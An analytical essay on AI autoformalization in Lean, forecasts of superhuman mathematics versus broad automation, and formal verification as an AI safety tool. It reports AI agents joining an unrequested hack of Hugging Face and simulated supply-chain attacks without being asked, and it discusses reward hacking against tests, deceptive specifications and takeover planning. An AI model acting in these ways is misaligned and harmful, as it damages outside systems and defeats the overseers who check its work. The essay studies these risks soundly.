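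Claude Code with AIProver had the best result, but much of its gain didn't require a specially trained model. Claude Code scored 72.5 percent with Numina-Lean-Agent, a harness designed for Lean, about seven points less than with AIProver. Nearly all of the difference came from algebra and number theory. In logic and related fields, the two combinations scored 70.7 and 70.1 percent. Codex benefited more from AIProver, scoring 62.4 percent with it and 44.5 percent with Numina-Lean-Agent. If the pattern holds, specialised training will matter less as general models improve.

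The specialist also lowers costs. *AIProver* puts an attempt at $0.32 for AIProver alone, $1.55 with Claude Code, and $2.03 for Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent. If a system makes all four attempts at every theorem, the cost per success is

- 4 × $0.32 / 0.367, or about $3.50, for AIProver alone;
- 4 × $1.55 / 0.798, or about $7.80, with Claude Code;
- 4 × $2.03 / 0.725, or about $11.20, for Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent.

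AIProver alone costs the least per success but leaves almost two-thirds of the theorems unfinished. An author who needs every theorem in a paper would probably prefer the combination.

These results come from AIProver's own developers, and AI models did the judging. The passages are also self-contained, so the test leaves out much of the work of reading a paper, where a theorem may depend on a definition ten pages earlier and on results from other papers.

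General models also helped to create AIProver. They rewrote the harness and turned Mizar's proofs into prose. Some of the Lean training examples came from a stronger "teacher" model, which was probably a general model too. AIProver can work on its own once trained, but that doesn't show that anyone could have built it without general AI.

### Is general ability a prerequisite?

The case for saying that routine formalization requires a general model can be set out in four premises:

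1. Formalizing a paper involves reading prose, choosing definitions and managing a long project, as well as proving theorems.
2. These tasks require broad knowledge of language, mathematics and programming.
3. An AI system can acquire that knowledge only by pretraining on a broad collection of text.
4. A system with such pretraining is a general model, or can easily become one.

Formalization almost certainly involves more than proving. The Galois essay, Goedel-Prover's results, and the unfaithful statements that experts found in Paper2Lean's output all support this.

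It is less certain how broad the required knowledge is. A formalizer has to understand phrases such as "by a similar argument" and know which conditions authors in a field take for granted, but this is knowledge of mathematics and of how mathematicians write. A system could have this knowledge without knowing anything about law, medicine or running a business.

The claim that a model needs pretraining on general text is plausible for reading papers but wrong for proof search. Urban's provers learned from formal libraries instead and still proved most of the Mizar library. But the statements they were given were already in formal language, so their success doesn't show whether a model could learn to read papers from mathematical writing alone.

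The weakest premise is that a broadly pretrained model must have general ability. Developers can train such a model so heavily for Lean that it becomes poor at other work, or never teach it other work at all. The resulting formalizer would be specialised even though it depended on general AI research. Defenders of the argument can reply that whoever owns the base model could also train it for other jobs. That is a good reason to expect capable general models to exist by the time specialised formalizers do, but the formalizers themselves need not be general.

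Axiom Math's formalization of the Stacks Project would be the best evidence against the argument that formalization needs a general model if its agents were narrowly specialised and its definitions faithful, because writing thousands of interdependent definitions requires much more than proving supplied statements. It can't settle the question without an independent audit and details of the base model. Axiom Prover's leaderboard results are easier to verify, but they mostly concern proving supplied statements, where general ability matters least.

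The Galois essay predicts that general AI systems will overtake carefully designed specialised ones, as they did in translation and image recognition. The small gap between Claude Code's two best combinations supports this. General models could become the usual way to formalize papers just because mathematicians already have access to them, even if the task doesn't require them.

### An experiment that could decide

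The most direct test would be to train two models of the same size with the same amount of compute, one only on formal libraries, mathematical papers and textbooks, and the other also on general text and ordinary software. Both would then receive the same training against Lean and use the same harness.

The developers would have to keep general models out of the narrow model's training. If Claude wrote the practice problems or a larger model supplied example proofs, some of their general knowledge could reach the narrow model. The harness would also have to be human-written, or at least predate the experiment.

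Each model would then receive the PDFs of new papers chosen at random from several fields, and experts would check every formal statement it wrote. The models would also try to prove the same theorems with correct formal statements supplied, to separate errors in reading the papers from failures in proving the theorems.

If the narrow model did as well as the broad one on whole papers, general pretraining would be unnecessary. If it kept up only when someone supplied the statements, it could still assist a general model, as AIProver does. If it failed both tests, the result would be harder to interpret, because the narrow model might have had too little text to learn from. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of mathematical writing would help, since a gap that shrank with more text would suggest a shortage of data.

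Researchers should also test the broad model on other work, such as legal drafting or business planning, before and after training it for Lean. If it became much worse at that work while learning to formalize papers reliably, a specialised system would be enough for formalization, even if it had to be trained from a general model.

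## Does routine formalization come before AI that can do most other work?

Routine formalization is arriving later than AI models that can do many kinds of work, but probably earlier than AI that does most of the work people are paid to do at a computer. "Broadly capable AI" can refer to either of these, or to something in between:

- One model that is competent at many tasks. Claude and GPT fitted this description before they formalized any research, so this came first. Whether a specialised prover could manage without such a model is unsettled.
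- A model that is better than most professionals at most computer work. In 2026 the leading models still fell short of this, although they could already formalize long papers.
- Broad automation, in which AI actually does most paid computer work. This depends on employers as well as on models, so it could come years after the ability exists.

### Hilton's case for mathematics first

*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (Hilton, 2025) argues that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI could plausibly be "vastly superhuman" at mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment at the Alignment Research Center, called such mathematical ability a serious possibility within four to eight years, between 2029 and 2033.

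To meet Hilton's standard, an AI must take a problem for which a human mathematician could have found an ordinary proof in, say, ten years, and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours. Routine formalization requires much less, and reliable translation into formal language is one of the steps in his argument. If he is right, routine formalization should therefore come earlier still.

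Hilton starts from the comparison with games and says that researchers have needed relatively little effort to build superhuman AI where a computer can easily check success. A model also has to explore new approaches and practice on problems of gradually increasing difficulty, but he thinks these obstacles are easier to overcome. The December 2025 AGI Friday newsletter *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* makes the same generalization about any task with clear enough criteria for success.

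Progress in mathematics had also been fast. In four years, AI had gone from struggling with grade-school problems to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture came ten months later, and the mathematician Noga Alon called the conjecture "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry.

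Hilton argued that a model couldn't surpass human ability by learning only from a fixed collection of human solutions. It would also need a way to generate problems automatically, varied enough to cover the mathematics people care about and finely graded in difficulty. And it would need translation from ordinary mathematics into formal language that was reliable enough to stop the model from earning a reward by exploiting a mistranslation. He considered translation "basically a coding problem" and thought people found it hard largely because it is laborious.

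That was too optimistic, because although AI systems have more or less solved the coding part, the unfaithful statements in Paper2Lean all compiled. The mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof is a different failure. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, whose team found the mismatch, thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A model trained on such a translation would correctly learn that the theorem is true, but it could get credit for a written argument that nobody had checked.

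Finally, Hilton argued that AI had improved more slowly at work that is hard to check, such as managing a small business. Companies could train models on feedback from long projects in the real world, but that feedback is expensive, and the infrastructure to collect it might take years to build. Hilton therefore found a lag of two to five years or more quite plausible.

His forecast leaves out feedback from AI doing AI research, which could bring all these abilities at about the same time. It also leaves out catastrophes and coordinated slowdowns, which could prevent them all. He took "little broad automation" to mean that the world economy grows by less than 10 percent a year. That is a loose bound, because an economy growing at 10 percent a year doubles in about 7.3 years, and AI could upend whole occupations while growth stays below that rate.

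About a year later, Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, wrote of mathematics that "if anything, I was underestimating the pace of progress".

### Does the checking have to be formal?

A commenter on Hilton's post questioned whether superhuman mathematics needs formalization at all. They guessed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won their Olympiad medals by getting models to check ordinary proofs more robustly, which is mostly how people have got better at mathematics too. If that kind of checking keeps improving, it might also work for other tasks that are fairly easy to check, including a lot of software engineering, and mathematics would then have much less of a head start over them.

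Hilton agreed about the Olympiad, but guessed that the training had still relied on known answers or reference solutions, which don't exist for problems that humans can't solve. He also pointed out that AI was already more proficient with proof assistants than most mathematicians, so using them would be natural. He said he wasn't confident of this. He expected AI progress on easily checked software tasks to stay close to its progress in mathematics, and progress on most jobs in the economy to lag.

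The evidence since then slightly favors the commenter. More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof, so a model can produce new mathematics in bulk without a formal check on each result. However, OpenAI may have used Lean heavily to train that model.

Another commenter took the point about software further, using the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which a proof is a program. The statement it proves is the program's type, which describes what the program takes in and returns. Paper2Lean's one-word proof `id`, for example, is a program. On this view, a superhuman mathematician would be a superhuman programmer almost by definition. The argument works only when somebody has stated precisely what the program should do. Most commercial software begins with a vague request, and finding out what the customer meant is also a fidelity problem.

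Hilton's decision to leave out AI research drew a more serious objection. A commenter expected AI that is superhuman at easily checked tasks to speed up AI research substantially, and suspected that Hilton's conclusion depended heavily on the exclusion. Full automation of research engineering, for example, might make AI progress three times as fast. At that speed, a lag of two to five years would shrink to between 8 and 20 months. It probably wouldn't shrink that much, since feedback from a year-long business project takes a year to arrive however fast the research goes. The commenter still found Hilton's conclusion plausible, and agreed more strongly with a weaker version in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but can't yet fully automate AI research.

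Commenters also disagreed somewhat about how much of the economy would stay hard to check. One reply noted that a failed proof attempt does almost no harm, because the AI can just try again, and that few real jobs are like that. Another suggested that if formal problems became nearly free to solve, industries might restate their own problems formally. A company that now spends six months and $50,000 on each prototype might go through dozens a day for $1,000. The commenter said they knew of no such industry.

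### A market that excludes AGI

Manifold has a market on almost the same question, *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet*. For a "yes", AI must solve any problem that fits on one page and that a team of Fields medalists could solve, and it must beat the best humans on cost and speed. It doesn't have to choose good questions. The market is void if AGI, defined as AI that automates essentially all work people can do remotely, comes first.

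The price was 18 percent on 13 September 2025 in one copy of the Manifold page and 19 percent on 29 October, with 87 traders. Both figures predate everything AI did in mathematics in 2026, and the price has very likely risen since.

Even in 2025 the price was weak evidence about which would come first. Let *a* be the probability that AGI comes before superhuman mathematics and before 2030. A price of 19 percent then implies a probability of 0.19 × (1 − *a*) that superhuman mathematics comes first and before 2030. If *a* is 10 percent, mathematics has a 17 percent chance of coming first, and there is a 73 percent chance that neither arrives by 2030. The price mostly reflected traders' doubt that AI would become superhuman at mathematics by 2030, and hardly depended on whether they expected AGI to come first.

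In April 2026, a smaller Manifold market with no condition about AGI, *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems*, implied an 18 percent chance that this would happen by the end of 2030. Only 12 people had traded on it.

By November 2026 AI had met part of Hilton's own standard. The Riemann hypothesis had resisted mathematicians for 167 years, so it was far harder than a ten-year problem. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps of the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. But the work took about six weeks and involved a professional number theorist, while Hilton had in mind a couple of hours and no help. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) judged AI models to be "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The autumn's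 results make that judgment hard to maintain for proving theorems, though it may still be right about the rest of a mathematician's job.

### How far formalization had got by the autumn

In October 2026 Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the CNRS and Sorbonne University in Paris, wrote that formalizing research had gone from possible to easy in six months. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) lists what he and his collaborators had formalized in the previous two or three weeks, including his 145-page paper with Vlad Vicol and the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, a classic result about fluid flow. The paper took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of Lean, and the theorem took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines. In April he hadn't expected to be formalizing his own papers by the end of the year.

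His setup requires a $200-a-month subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, ideally both. One agent manages the project with a dependency map like Prove2Me's and locks the key statements in Lean so that other agents can't change them. A cheap model then writes most of the code and gets about 80 percent of it right, and stronger models repair the rest.

Other mathematicians report much the same. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, 20 November) gives prompts that it says can formalize any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond mathlib. When the three began in February and March, they had to design special workflows, which have since become largely unnecessary. Mitchell Taylor presents the method to a wider audience in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), on Buzzard's blog, and says that any mathematician with a subscription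 to a leading AI model can follow the instructions. Buzzard added that he probably wouldn't have believed this in 2024.

All of them are enthusiasts, and Armstrong works in an area where he has already formalized a good deal. The author also still has to settle what the statements mean, which is why Liehr and colleagues tell mathematicians to learn to read Lean. The system in *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet 2026) stops and prompts the author whenever a statement has more than one reading. An author can resolve these ambiguities in her own paper much more easily than a referee could. So by late 2026, formalizing one's own papers was practical for many mathematicians in fields that mathlib covers well, although nobody has counted how many do it.

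### The same models at other work

Armstrong's agents run in Claude Code and Codex, which are made for writing software, and this is probably no coincidence. In *AutoformBench*, Cabannes (2026) tested leading models on 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether the model could build the definitions and lemmas that the library lacked. Programming also involves a lot of building what a library lacks, so formalization and software engineering should improve together.

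Software was, if anything, slightly ahead of mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* finds that in most generations, models did better at software engineering than their overall scores would suggest and lagged in mathematics, though the gap in mathematics may be narrowing with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The pattern may not hold for other companies' models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, a month before GPT-5.6 Sol finished formalizing class field theory. One forecaster's predictions also failed first in software. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts that a January forecast about software tasks already looked too cautious by early March. A forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal seemed to fail only in the summer, and that case proved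 ambiguous.

AI hacking didn't lag behind formalization either. In July, a month before the Fermat run, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that even skeptics once agreed on what would be reasons to panic. Two he names are AI agents that escape containment to hack websites and AI that solves Millennium Prize problems, and he thinks both have now happened.

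The models fell behind on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models on hacking, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute counted how often a model in a simulation attacked outside targets through the software they relied on, without being asked to. It had switched off Astra's safeguards against hacking for the test.

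| Model | Formalization | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | most of the work on Theo's seven papers | engineering done on both research questions, both results rejected |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 million lines for the Erdős counterexample | similar result on one of the research questions; simulated attack completed in 6.3% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | search for the best published proof in an Armstrong project | simulated attack completed in 29.2% of runs |

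The case studies fit Hilton's argument, because a computer can check whether code runs but judging whether a result answers the question takes an expert. Two case studies are too few, though, to establish how good a model is at research.

Mathematicians notice the same unevenness within their own work. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) estimates that AI makes its author about 50 percent more productive, although it often does in minutes what used to take hours. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and leaves the rest unchanged. Productivity then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), so a 50 percent gain means *f* is one third. The other two thirds would be things like coming up with theorems and reorganizing an argument until it is clear. On those figures, even instant proofs wouldn't make this mathematician more than 1.5 times as productive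 unless AI got better at the rest.

### Adoption and revenue

Companies have the same problem on a larger scale. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) finds that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37 percent. AI adoption among US firms of all sizes, as measured by a Census question, rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026).

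Broad automation was clearly not under way by these measures in the year that AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. But some of the gap between mathematics and the economy exists because surveys are slow to register change. A formal proof becomes public within weeks of compiling, while a firm has to buy a tool, reorganize around it and close its books before any effect on earnings shows up.

Revenue is a quicker indicator, and by that measure Hilton's forecast looks too slow. In 2025 he estimated AI companies' revenue at around 0.01 percent of world GDP. OpenAI was projecting tenfold growth over four years. Hilton extended that growth for another four years and got 1 percent by 2033, which he called a very bullish forecast by ordinary standards. On that path, the share would reach 0.1 percent in 2029.

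AI revenue may have reached that level already. In August, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. In September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the OpenAI figure is especially uncertain because it is much higher than one from six weeks before. Taken at face value, the two figures add up to about $135 billion, or 0.11 percent of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. If AI revenue grew tenfold every four years from there, it would reach 1 percent of GDP in about 2030, three years ahead of Hilton's bullish case. That would still be a long way from AI doing most computer work, although customers may get much more value from AI than they pay for.

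### One training process, several abilities

The order of events in 2026 fits Hilton's argument, but it would also fit a different one. If training raises a model's general ability, and formalization requires less of it than most office jobs do, formalization would arrive first even if automatic checking played no part. It would also arrive first if practice against Lean improves a model at formal tasks and little else. Outsiders can't tell from the dates which of these happened, because the same companies trained the same models to do mathematics, write software and find security holes.

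If rising general ability is driving progress in formalization, each improvement suggests that AI is getting closer to doing other work. If most of the progress comes from practice against Lean, AI could advance much faster in mathematics than in office work, where training depends on a different, slower kind of feedback. Testing a model on business planning before and after its training in Lean would also help distinguish these explanations. If the training made no difference to its planning, the dates of mathematical milestones would be a poor guide to when broad automation will arrive.

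Nobody can measure the length of the gap yet, because broad automation hasn't happened. Hilton's estimate of two to five years or more assumes no feedback from AI research, which looked doubtful by the autumn. In September, Anthropic (2026) said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure is uncertain. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

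If AI met Hilton's full standard for mathematics at the start of 2027, his lag would put AI that can do most other work between 2029 and 2032, or later. If AI research went three times as fast and the whole lag shrank in proportion, such AI would arrive between September 2027 and September 2028. Employers would still have to adopt it, and at the recent pace of six percentage points a year, the share of US firms using any AI would not reach half until about 2031.

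## What would cheap formalization change for AI safety, and would hastening it help?

Cheap formalization would help AI safety most by making it practical to prove that software does what it should. It would also let people rely on some AI work that they can't follow. It would do far less to show that an AI system is safe in the physical world, because someone would still have to describe that world and define harm. Extra money for better provers would probably change little, since AI companies are building them anyway. Money for specifications, audits and the adoption of verified software should help more.

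### Verified software

To verify a program, someone writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must and must not do, and then proves that the code meets it. The proof covers all inputs, unlike a test, which tries only some. As with a formalized paper, the formal statement has to mean what its author intended.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who directs the program of that name at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), recounts that verified software held up under sustained attack in an earlier DARPA program, HACMS. Testers attacked components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of proving software correct has grown steeply with the size of the system. AI could change that, and Ilya Sergey's work with Claude on the Move language suggests it has begun to.

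Some useful specifications are short. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That is true of the login itself, but they also want to protect password resets (Tegmark and Omohundro 2023, *Provably safe systems*), and a thief who tricks a company into resetting a password will have valid credentials and so meet the specification.

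*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests that AI could replace old software wholesale. An AI system would infer from the existing code what its programmers meant it to do, then write a verified version. If the system mistakes a security hole for an intended feature, it will reproduce the hole and prove that the new version has it.

Correct software can't prevent failures that have other causes. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that internal bugs would not make the onboard software fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the essay attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. Removing every software fault would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to about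 40 percent.

Verification should do more to protect computers on the internet, because attackers often get in through faulty software. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 made that threat much more pressing.

### Cryptography, for defenders and attackers

Cryptographic software can fail because programmers implemented an algorithm wrongly or because the algorithm itself is weak. Verification deals well with implementation errors. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries.

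Weak algorithms are harder to rule out, because the security of nearly all practical ciphers depends on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. In July 2026 Anthropic showed that AI can undermine assumptions of this kind. One target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient confirm who sent a message. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST.

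HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but they didn't know whether one could be found efficiently. Mythos found one. Discovering, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

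The other main target was AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The version that Mythos studied scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the safety margin. One stage of the best attack on seven rounds had to try 256 values. Mythos devised a "fingerprint" that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try them all. Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, but Mythos saved work elsewhere to make up for it.

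| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack found by Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version | cost of about 2⁶⁴ | cost of about 2³⁸ |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ message pairs and 2⁸⁶ work | fewer than 2³⁰ messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | over 2⁷⁰ message pairs and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | practical recovery of the full key |

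The attack on HAWK-256 now takes about 67 million times less computation. The HAWK and AES results each cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The results on the ciphers LEA and Serpent are preliminary. CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* calls the work a major breakthrough for AI-driven codebreaking. None of it threatens a system in use, since nobody has deployed HAWK and the full versions of AES, LEA and Serpent remain unbroken.

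Finding a flaw in a proposed standard protects people, because the designers can fix the standard or drop it. A flaw in a deployed cipher would be much more dangerous. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve, and an attacker with $100,000 could look for weaknesses in them.

Formalization is of little use to such an attacker, who can test a practical attack by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it, without proving anything. But the mathematical ability that helps a model formalize a paper probably also helps it find attacks, so speeding up progress in formalization may also speed up the discovery of attacks.

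### Theoretical alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and part of it consists of theorems. Dalrymple and colleagues cite results showing that most kinds of data about a person's preferences, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different sets of preferences. They also hope for a theory of how neural networks generalize, which could let developers use limited tests to predict how a system will behave in situations they haven't tested.

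AI that proves and checks theorems quickly would let small teams try many more ideas of this kind. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton expects it to significantly speed up the mathematical part of alignment research and says it already helps in his own. One commenter on his post thought it would be among "the saddest ways we would die" if alignment were solvable this way and too few theorists were prompting AI systems to do it.

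The main obstacle is choosing what to prove. Hilton mentions "philosophical hurdles", and another commenter got the impression from mathematicians that their bottleneck is often new ideas rather than proofs. To prove that a chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, for example, a developer would need definitions of belief and harm. Someone who formalizes a paper can compare the Lean statement with the original text, but the developer has no such text because finding the right definitions is the research.

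AI can help theorists test a proposed definition by finding cases where the definition gives an absurd answer. That would save them from building on bad definitions, although a definition that survives such tests may still be wrong. Counting every fast proof as progress on alignment would therefore be misleading.

### Work that people can't follow

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies on the fact that finding a proof can be extremely hard while checking it is easy. The checker for one proof language, MetaMath, is only 300 lines of Python. A proof can be checked regardless of who or what produced it, so people can use a result from an AI system they neither understand nor trust.

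AI should be able to find long proofs by splitting them into independent parts. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so searching for each part separately takes far less work. If a proof consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, candidates. If it splits into two independent halves of 20 choices each, there are only 2²⁰ + 2²⁰, or about 2.1 million. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem split the proof into thousands of such parts.

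Anthropic's attack on AES shows how much people could gain from formal proofs. Mythos worked out the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They couldn't test it by running it, because it needs more encrypted messages than anyone could collect. With a formal proof that the attack works in the claimed time, they would have had to check only the statement and its definitions.

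Proofs also give a model better feedback in training than tests do. A program can pass every test and still be wrong, so a model may learn to satisfy the tests instead of solving the task. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then ran Safeguarded AI, points out that a proof must cover all cases, which makes cheating much harder. On the TWIML AI Podcast, Szegedy similarly contrasts formal reasoning with the informal reasoning of language models, which is open to errors and subversion.

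All this depends on who writes the statement. The experts who audited Paper2Lean found unintended mistakes by a system that was meant to be faithful. A system with a reason to mislead its users could deliberately choose a definition with a gap and then prove a valid theorem about it. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so people will have to inspect these especially carefully. Faults in the proof checker are a further risk, though independent checkers reduce it.

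Much of the AI work that matters for safety has no theorem to check. An AI system may recommend an experiment, a policy or a change to another model's training. It can prove individual claims behind its advice, but people still have to judge whether the advice is good.

### Requiring a proof before an AI acts

Tegmark and Omohundro want dangerous equipment to refuse any instruction that comes without a proof of safety. Their plan has three steps:

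1. AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. AI systems turn these into "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that running it will meet a formal specification.
3. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run code that fails. A drone, a DNA synthesizer and the chips that run AI models would each have a specification suited to their risks.

People would write the specifications with help from AI, and no AI would write the proof checker. The hardware would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. Further proofs would govern changes to the rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

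The plan relies heavily on automated proof because people could never write proofs for so much software. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI was not yet good enough to write them but hoped it soon would be, and that part of the forecast has held up well.

They argue that only proof can guarantee safety. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of steps must violate it, and a hostile AI may find that sequence. This is correct for a fixed machine, but a proof can exist and be too long to find. Even 1,000 bits of memory have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible states. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that an attack exists. A proof also covers only what the formal model describes.

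Neural networks are also too messy to verify easily, so Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed systems to be mostly ordinary code. A model could write down what it has learned as a program, but they concede that this may require human-level general AI, by which time it could be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the network and extract its algorithm. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which researchers recovered a network's method for adding numbers as Python code and proved that it works for all numbers.

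Another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, expresses doubt that explicit software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that neural networks are better at learning, but not at running what they have learned. That is an interesting possibility, but supporting it would take a much harder example than addition, which is far from what a language model does.

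Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which adds three components to an AI that need not be readable code. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

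For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the vehicle, the road, the weather and the behavior of other road users. The specification would be a set of rules, some taking priority over others. While the car is driving, a monitor would check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions would take over and maintain fewer guarantees.

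The verifier in this proposal needs automated proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI system on the mathematical and computer science literature, using the loop that Szegedy, a co-author, described in 2020. They argue that a system trained only on these subjects, and which interacts only with a proof checker, would have little opportunity to seek power. But the AI systems that formalized research in 2026 were mostly general models, some of which could also hack computers, so that safeguard is largely missing.

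### Can anyone state safety for the physical world?

Critics of these proposals think that proving is easier than modeling the world accurately. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can model the most serious threats well enough for a proof to guarantee anything about the world.

Its main example is a DNA synthesizer that must never produce anything harmful. According to the paper, predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain fills 1.4 petabytes.

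Even with a perfect proof, a buyer would have to know that the machine they bought matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden back door or defective chip. Users of an online chatbot have the same problem, since they can't see which system is answering them. This is a strong objection to the hope that anyone could check a safety proof with very little trust, because the hardware, unlike the proof, is hard to check.

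*Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Its speaker, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older version of the objection, Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physical theory changes.

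Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They propose including uncertainty in the world model, and they give a simple formula for how model error weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 1,000 and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 37 percent. To guarantee 99 percent over the same 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in 100,000.

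They also argue that if an AI could reliably plan a takeover, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I think this inference is too quick, because an attacker needs an accurate model of only one plan that works, while a defender has to cover every plan that might. The AI's model could also be impossible for people to read.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing, where regulators and outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage, but it supports writing the assumptions down more than it supports the claim that the result will be a strong guarantee.

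A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* thinks the essay criticizes an exaggerated version of the proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues also list much narrower goals, such as a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving that a machine never produces any sequence on a fixed list doesn't require simulating the human body. But the proof gives no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list, and a very capable AI might design one.

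The same trade-off applies to human behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people as a set of possible reactions and proving safety for all of them. This approach works for a car, which can keep its distance whatever a pedestrian does. But hardly any useful answer from a chatbot can be proved harmless if the model includes every way a reader might use it.

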